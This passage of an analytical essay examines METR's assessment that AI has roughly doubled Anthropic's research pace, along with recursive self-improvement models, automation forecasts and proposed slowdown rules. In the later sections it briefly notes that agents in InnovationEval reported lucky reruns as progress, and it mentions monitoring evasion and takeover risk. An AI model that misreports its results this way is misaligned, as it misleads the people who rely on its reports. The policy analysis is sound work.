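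Ruling out computing power still leaves several possible causes besides AI. People may have had better ideas, or the company may have bought better training data or reorganized its teams. Headcount is a poor guide to these because one unusually good researcher can matter more than a hundred ordinary hires. Anthropic itself credited people with the advance in Mythos Preview after interviewing them. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was responsible.

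The 80% figure is also easy to misread because it is AI's share of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes the present pace about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. For AI alone to double the pace while causing 80% of the acceleration, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before. That is within the range METR considers possible, but well above its central estimate.

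Cotra estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, and AI assistance speeds up only the search for better methods. If better methods normally supply half of the progress, they have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If they normally supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

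Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. Cotra's simple model treats the two as equally important. With no extra computing power for experiments, labor has to grow by the square of the speedup, so research that is 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra then raises the estimate to around 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is higher than the 3.5 times that Greenblatt's formula requires to double research speed, mainly because Cotra counts the growth of training compute separately.

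An uplift of 10 is close to the average of 12 in Anthropic's informal staff polls. This only weakly supports METR's assessment, because the polls are unreliable and Cotra's answer more than doubles from one end of the assumed range to the other. But the calculation conflicts with Anthropic's April reasoning, which implied that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40. If AI has nearly doubled the pace, either researchers are getting far more help than even they think, or Anthropic gave too little weight to labor in its April estimate. The second explanation seems much more likely.

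### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had relied on. Anthropic said it restricted the evidence because rival companies could use the confidential details to move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

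As a result, most public debate has been about the capabilities index, although METR gave more weight to other evidence. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR itself is more cautious. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, and that another reader of the full report might reach a different conclusion.

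Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning behind one of the assessment's most important findings.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the missing evidence. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that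 Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the evidence if it shows which training methods worked best, because publishing it could speed up the race that the company says it wants to slow. This is a weaker reason not to show the evidence in confidence to a second group of evaluators, who could say whether they agreed with METR without revealing any method.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

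In its companion review of the August risk report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, even though they posed little catastrophic risk. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the danger is still low.

Cotra goes further, concluding from the public version of the report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She argues that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, which meets the first condition, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, which meets the second. The threshold's wording supports her conclusion, because Anthropic needs only to "observe or expect" the doubling, in Cotra's paraphrase, and AI needs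 only to be a plausible cause.

One good reason to hesitate is the baseline, which the policy defines as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic's own earlier pace is the natural choice, and METR used it. But if nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI reached a pace only a little below Anthropic's current one in 2024, with hardly any help from agents. Anthropic would be far from doubling that pace. Because Anthropic wrote the policy about its own progress, this objection matters less for whether it has met the definition than for whether the definition identifies something new and dangerous.

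The other reason is that the policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks with gradable answers. Progress on messier work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts, based on the capabilities index, of the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. The forecasts were 33 times too high for OpenAI's work and 41 times too high for Google's.

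A gap of that size doesn't by itself show that models are improving more slowly on real work, because they could be far behind on it and still be improving at the same rate. Naam's more relevant finding is that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. However, four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers may have been giving their agents harder or vaguer tasks.

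White wrote in the letter that Anthropic "broadly agree[s] with the report's conclusions". White repeated METR's findings that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the earlier period, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. These two findings are close to the two conditions in Anthropic's policy, but the letter doesn't mention the threshold.

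## What partial automation implies for recursive self-improvement

A company can double the pace of its research while people still direct all of it, so Anthropic could cross its early warning threshold and still be far from recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of machines that improve themselves to the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

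Good's argument assumes a machine that needs no human help, whereas Claude led about a quarter of the work at one company in August 2026. The implications for recursive self-improvement depend on how much the remaining human work slows the rest.

### What would count as full automation

The automation levels describe one kind of task at a time, and on that scale a company would be fully automated if all its work were at AL5. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a test of the whole company instead. AI research and development would count as fully automated if the leading AI developer could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra describes the 25% threshold as pretty arbitrary.

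The two standards can conflict. A company with 99% of its work at AL5 would fail the removal test if the other 1% was deciding what to train next and its agents did that badly. A company with no work at AL5 could pass if its staff reviewed a thousand experiments a month and changed only two. So Anthropic's report of no work at AL5 doesn't prove that its researchers are indispensable. Controlled tests such as InnovationEval, in which agents working alone couldn't match a recent human invention, are better evidence that they are.

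The removal test measures only the speed of research. Human reviewers who catch two dangerous faults a month may add almost nothing to that speed, so a company could pass the test and still badly need them. No developer is likely to run the full test, but one could leave a single project to AI agents for a month and compare it with a similar project that kept its staff.

Cotra also defines three milestones for AI in a field. AI reaches "adequacy" when some output would continue without people. Farming has never reached this point, because tractors have raised yields enormously but would stand idle without people. AI reaches "parity" when a field would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people, though people may still be much better at some important tasks. AI reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer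 play worse. Cotra's 25% test falls somewhere beyond parity.

An AI company might lose 40% of its pace without AI and all of it without people. These losses don't have to add up to 100%, because AI and people make each other more productive. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic concerns the loss from removing AI, and is little help in predicting what would happen if the people left.

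In April 2026, Cotra thought AI was close to adequate at AI research, but not quite there. She expected that agents left entirely alone would probably get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, since nobody would hand research over to agents that could only just do it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity might take another couple.

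### How improvement could feed on itself

Economists who study research often use a simple model of how knowledge accumulates, and it shows what would have to be true for AI progress to run away:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of a developer's software, meaning the capability the developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Its growth rate is a percentage per year. E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

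When people supply the effort, E depends on hiring. When AI supplies all of it, E rises in proportion to A, because better software lets the same chips do more research. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Small differences between λ and β matter a lot over time. Suppose the software's quality takes a year to double the first time. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes three and a half months. If the two values are swapped, the tenth takes three and a half years.

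The outcome is different if a fixed share of the work can only be done by people. By Amdahl's law, if that share is 10% and people do it no faster than before, total effort can't exceed ten times its old level. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, growth could rise to about four times its old rate. It would then slow as ideas became harder to find, and return to the old rate once the software was about 32 times better. For the first few doublings, an outsider measuring only the pace of progress might not be able to distinguish this large but temporary burst from runaway growth.

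Automating more of the work raises the limit on research effort. Cutting the share that only people can do from 10% to 5% raises the maximum from 10 to 20 times the level without automation, and cutting it to 1% raises the maximum to 100 times. If the human share halved each time software quality doubled, effort could grow as fast as software quality, and growth would accelerate as it would under full automation, even with some people still involved. How fast the human share shrinks therefore matters more than its size on any given date.

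Anthropic's index doesn't measure the share of work that people can't hand over to AI. People could probably hand over a lot of the 74% that Claude didn't lead in August, but they may have to keep doing some of the supervision included in the 26% that it led.

The limit is also weaker if extra AI work can partly make up for scarce human work, as in the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used. If human work has a weight of *h*, growth accelerates when λ(1 − *h*) is greater than β. This requires λ to be more than about 11% greater than β if *h* is 10%, and more than twice β if *h* is 50%. On these assumptions, partial automation alone could start a runaway process, provided ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

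Whether they do is an open question. Researchers estimate the ratio λ/β by comparing how fast a type of software improved with how much effort people put into it. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated values below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. These estimates are very uncertain because records of past research effort are poor. Computing power also grew over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better chips.

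A fixed supply of chips would also make a runaway harder. If research depends on labor with an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, λ/β would then have to be above about 1.8 for a runaway. More efficient software offsets some of this by reducing the compute each experiment needs, unless researchers have to run experiments at the scale of the models they are trying to improve.

### Two readings and many curves

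Forecasters have nonetheless begun extending Anthropic's figures to predict when full automation will arrive. Their dates depend heavily on which curve they choose. The table assumes that Claude led exactly 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

| Curve through both readings | Share that Claude leads in December 2026 | When it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 43% | Late 2027 |
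| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 79% | Early 2027 |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% | 54% | Never |

An S-curve is a reasonable guess, because the spread of a new technology often starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But the two readings don't show where it would level off, and the lower S-curve fits them as well as the higher one.

Errors in the readings would also change these dates. If the correct figure for August was 18%, which is possible given how often employees disagreed with Claude's ratings, the straight line wouldn't reach 90% until September 2028. The S-curve that levels off at 100% would be delayed only until late March 2027. A December reading would narrow the possibilities considerably, because the three curves are far apart by then.

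All these dates are for AL4, where a person still supervises. Extending them to full autonomy (AL5) requires another assumption, because Anthropic's only published figure for that level is zero.

Benjamin Todd puts Claude leading Anthropic's research in mid-2027 and something close to full automation at the end of that year. These dates are near those of the straight-line projection, so they don't depend on the steepest part of an S-curve. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd added that other methods give similar results.

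Todd had been much more cautious when Claude Mythos Preview came out, arguing in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one model's high score might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two releases also beat the trend. METR's data on unreleased models later showed that the faster progress had continued, so Todd had good reason to take the possibility more seriously by November.

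### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast in the same week, mainly because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a demanding version of Cotra's parity, so people could still be useful when AI reaches it.

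All the forecasters now expect to reach this point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They used several methods.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
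|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of researcher uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

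The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and the last depends directly on METR's judgment about how much of the acceleration AI caused. From that judgment, the forecasters estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If Anthropic had mostly been catching up on reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, the earliest date would lose its main support. A lower estimate for May 2026, of 1.2 times, also moves that date later, because it implies that AI's contribution has been growing more slowly.

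The group's own model had forecast poorly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate is a sensible first response, but some may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

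Their earlier updates show how much a few months of news can change such forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that their dates had hardly changed and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. The large revision came twelve weeks later. It is reasonable to revise forecasts when new evidence arrives, but readers should expect the dates to move again.

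Three of the methods extend the recent rate of progress, staff's uplift estimates and the automation levels. They leave out any further speedup from automation itself, so they are conservative if AI's contribution keeps growing. They also leave out obstacles that nobody has met yet.

### Whether progress compounds while people choose the direction

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgment. If choosing research directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, people can spend most of their time on those choices, and each person steers far more research than before.

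This is a strong argument for a large gain but a weaker one for a compounding gain. Suppose choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time. Once Claude does everything else, the researcher can direct up to 20 times as much work but has no other tasks left to hand over. Progress then keeps accelerating only if something else changes. Claude might shorten the remaining 5%, perhaps by narrowing thirty possible experiments to the three most promising. The company could also hire more researchers or buy more chips, though it could do that without AI.

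Anthropic also thinks Claude's judgment may improve. Earlier models couldn't explain why a joke was funny or solve linguistic riddles, and later ones could. Claude's rising scores at choosing the next step in an investigation are further evidence of this. But anyone can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke is right, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction is good. Training models to choose research directions well may therefore be much harder than training them to explain jokes.

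In one of the three possible futures the essay describes, the trend stalls. The judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more data and computing power. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design that all current frontier models use. Shortages of chips, electricity or grid connections could also stall the trend. Even then, Anthropic expects existing models to change the economy a great deal, with companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

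In another scenario, AI does most of the development work while people keep setting directions and judging results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this scenario. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, though bottlenecks would keep appearing wherever work hadn't sped up. The last possibility is full recursive self-improvement, in which the pace of progress depends on computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods, and people mostly check what an AI-run laboratory produces. The wider world could still change slowly because, for example, even a more intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

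Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure is still following its trend. This is fair evidence about the next few months but weaker evidence about judgment, because researchers find judgment hardest to measure and because an S-curve looks like exponential growth until it begins to bend.

### Computing power, new ideas and useful targets

Before METR's assessment, most estimates found that faster engineering sped up overall AI progress only slightly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that engineers working 1.6 times as fast multiplied the overall pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor, experiments also need computing power, and better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Todd started from the same 1.6 and also got about 1.2.

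These estimates don't contradict METR's, which implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. But they show how automation could keep increasing without speeding up progress if every chip was already in use.

Todd proposes watching the price of computing power, because companies would pay more for chips if AI workers became able to turn them into valuable research. The price of renting chips had been falling by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. This is at most weak evidence, because ordinary customers using coding agents also need chips, and their demand could explain the rise without any change in AI research. If more productive AI research did cause the rise, the higher price would also make that research more expensive to expand.

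Another objection is that improving a score is the easy part of AI research. The podcaster Patel (2026) discusses Cindy Wu's version of this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. In Wu's version, someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can improve without gaming it, and build the data and practice tasks that make this possible. Wu considers this most of the work of building general AI.

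Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others could be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open problems in mathematics it solves. A method that does well on one measure is often useful elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it later proved good at generating text and images.

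Patel cites a study done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially, which machine learning researchers ordinarily do without needing experts in other fields.

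Patel's point about data is the stronger one because it identifies a large part of progress that agents could plausibly take over. The point about measures is less secure because the agents in InnovationEval reported lucky reruns as progress even when they had a clear score to aim for. A good measure of progress can also miss a lot, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's data on pretraining show.

Patel also concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. The prediction of superintelligence by 2030 rests on the hope that narrow skill at AI research will produce broader skills. If it does, models might become very good at improving AI well before they could run most ordinary businesses, so evidence from those businesses would give little warning. CSET similarly warns that an intelligence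 explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### Using the measures to slow development

If nobody can reliably predict a runaway, one response is to agree beforehand on when to slow down. Dario Amodei's essay of September 12, which Chan and Huamani quote, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and let governments block risky training. One proposal targets the feedback from AI to AI research by having a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

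Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a collection of news summaries, the company has delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI has also called for slower development but hasn't committed to concrete measures.

A waiting period delays the feedback but doesn't stop it, because the previous model keeps working in the meantime. If a developer produced a stronger model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of research for about 15% of its time as the newest model, and a 75-day wait would do so for more than 80%. To check that a company was complying, an evaluator would need usage records showing which model did the work. The automation index wouldn't be enough, because it rates how people and AI share a kind of task but doesn't record which version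 of Claude they use.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's view that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stands. He also quotes a METR employee who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A limit on chips would not account for that efficiency, whereas loss would fall as pretraining became more efficient.

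Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Second, developers can change the loss through the training setup or test format. Third, a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

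The summary includes Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At Anthropic's earlier rate of about 15 points a year, that is nearly a year and a half of progress, and a limit based on loss would have missed almost all of it. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so the same limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models show the same problem on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

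Loss also can't provide a single number for the whole industry yet, because each company measures it with its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall, but not the values themselves. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that a developer held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, so progress might jump when the limit was lifted.

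### Limits on computing power and on automation

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use their chips. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. Developers would then shift most of the computing power they use to make models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%.

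Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. The cap has the advantage of slowing automated and human researchers alike, since both need chips for experiments. But if AI keeps finding more efficient methods, the same 15% will produce more progress each year, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

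According to the Japanese summary, Kaplan favors combining measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Lorica, too, thinks the share of development work that AI does and progress in monitoring AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

The automation index could give earlier warning than a capability score, because a company hands work to its models before that work produces new models. METR needed about a year of capability scores to estimate that progress had doubled. In that time, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

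But a binding limit based on the index would be easy to evade. A rule against work at AL5 would still let a company have one person approve a thousand experiments a day, while a cap on AL4 would discourage it from handing even harmless repairs to AI. A narrower rule might require people to choose the experiments that go into a main training run, limit how many each person may approve, and have evaluators check a sample of the decisions. This would slow research most where human attention is scarce, and a developer would accept the delay more readily if its rivals faced it too.
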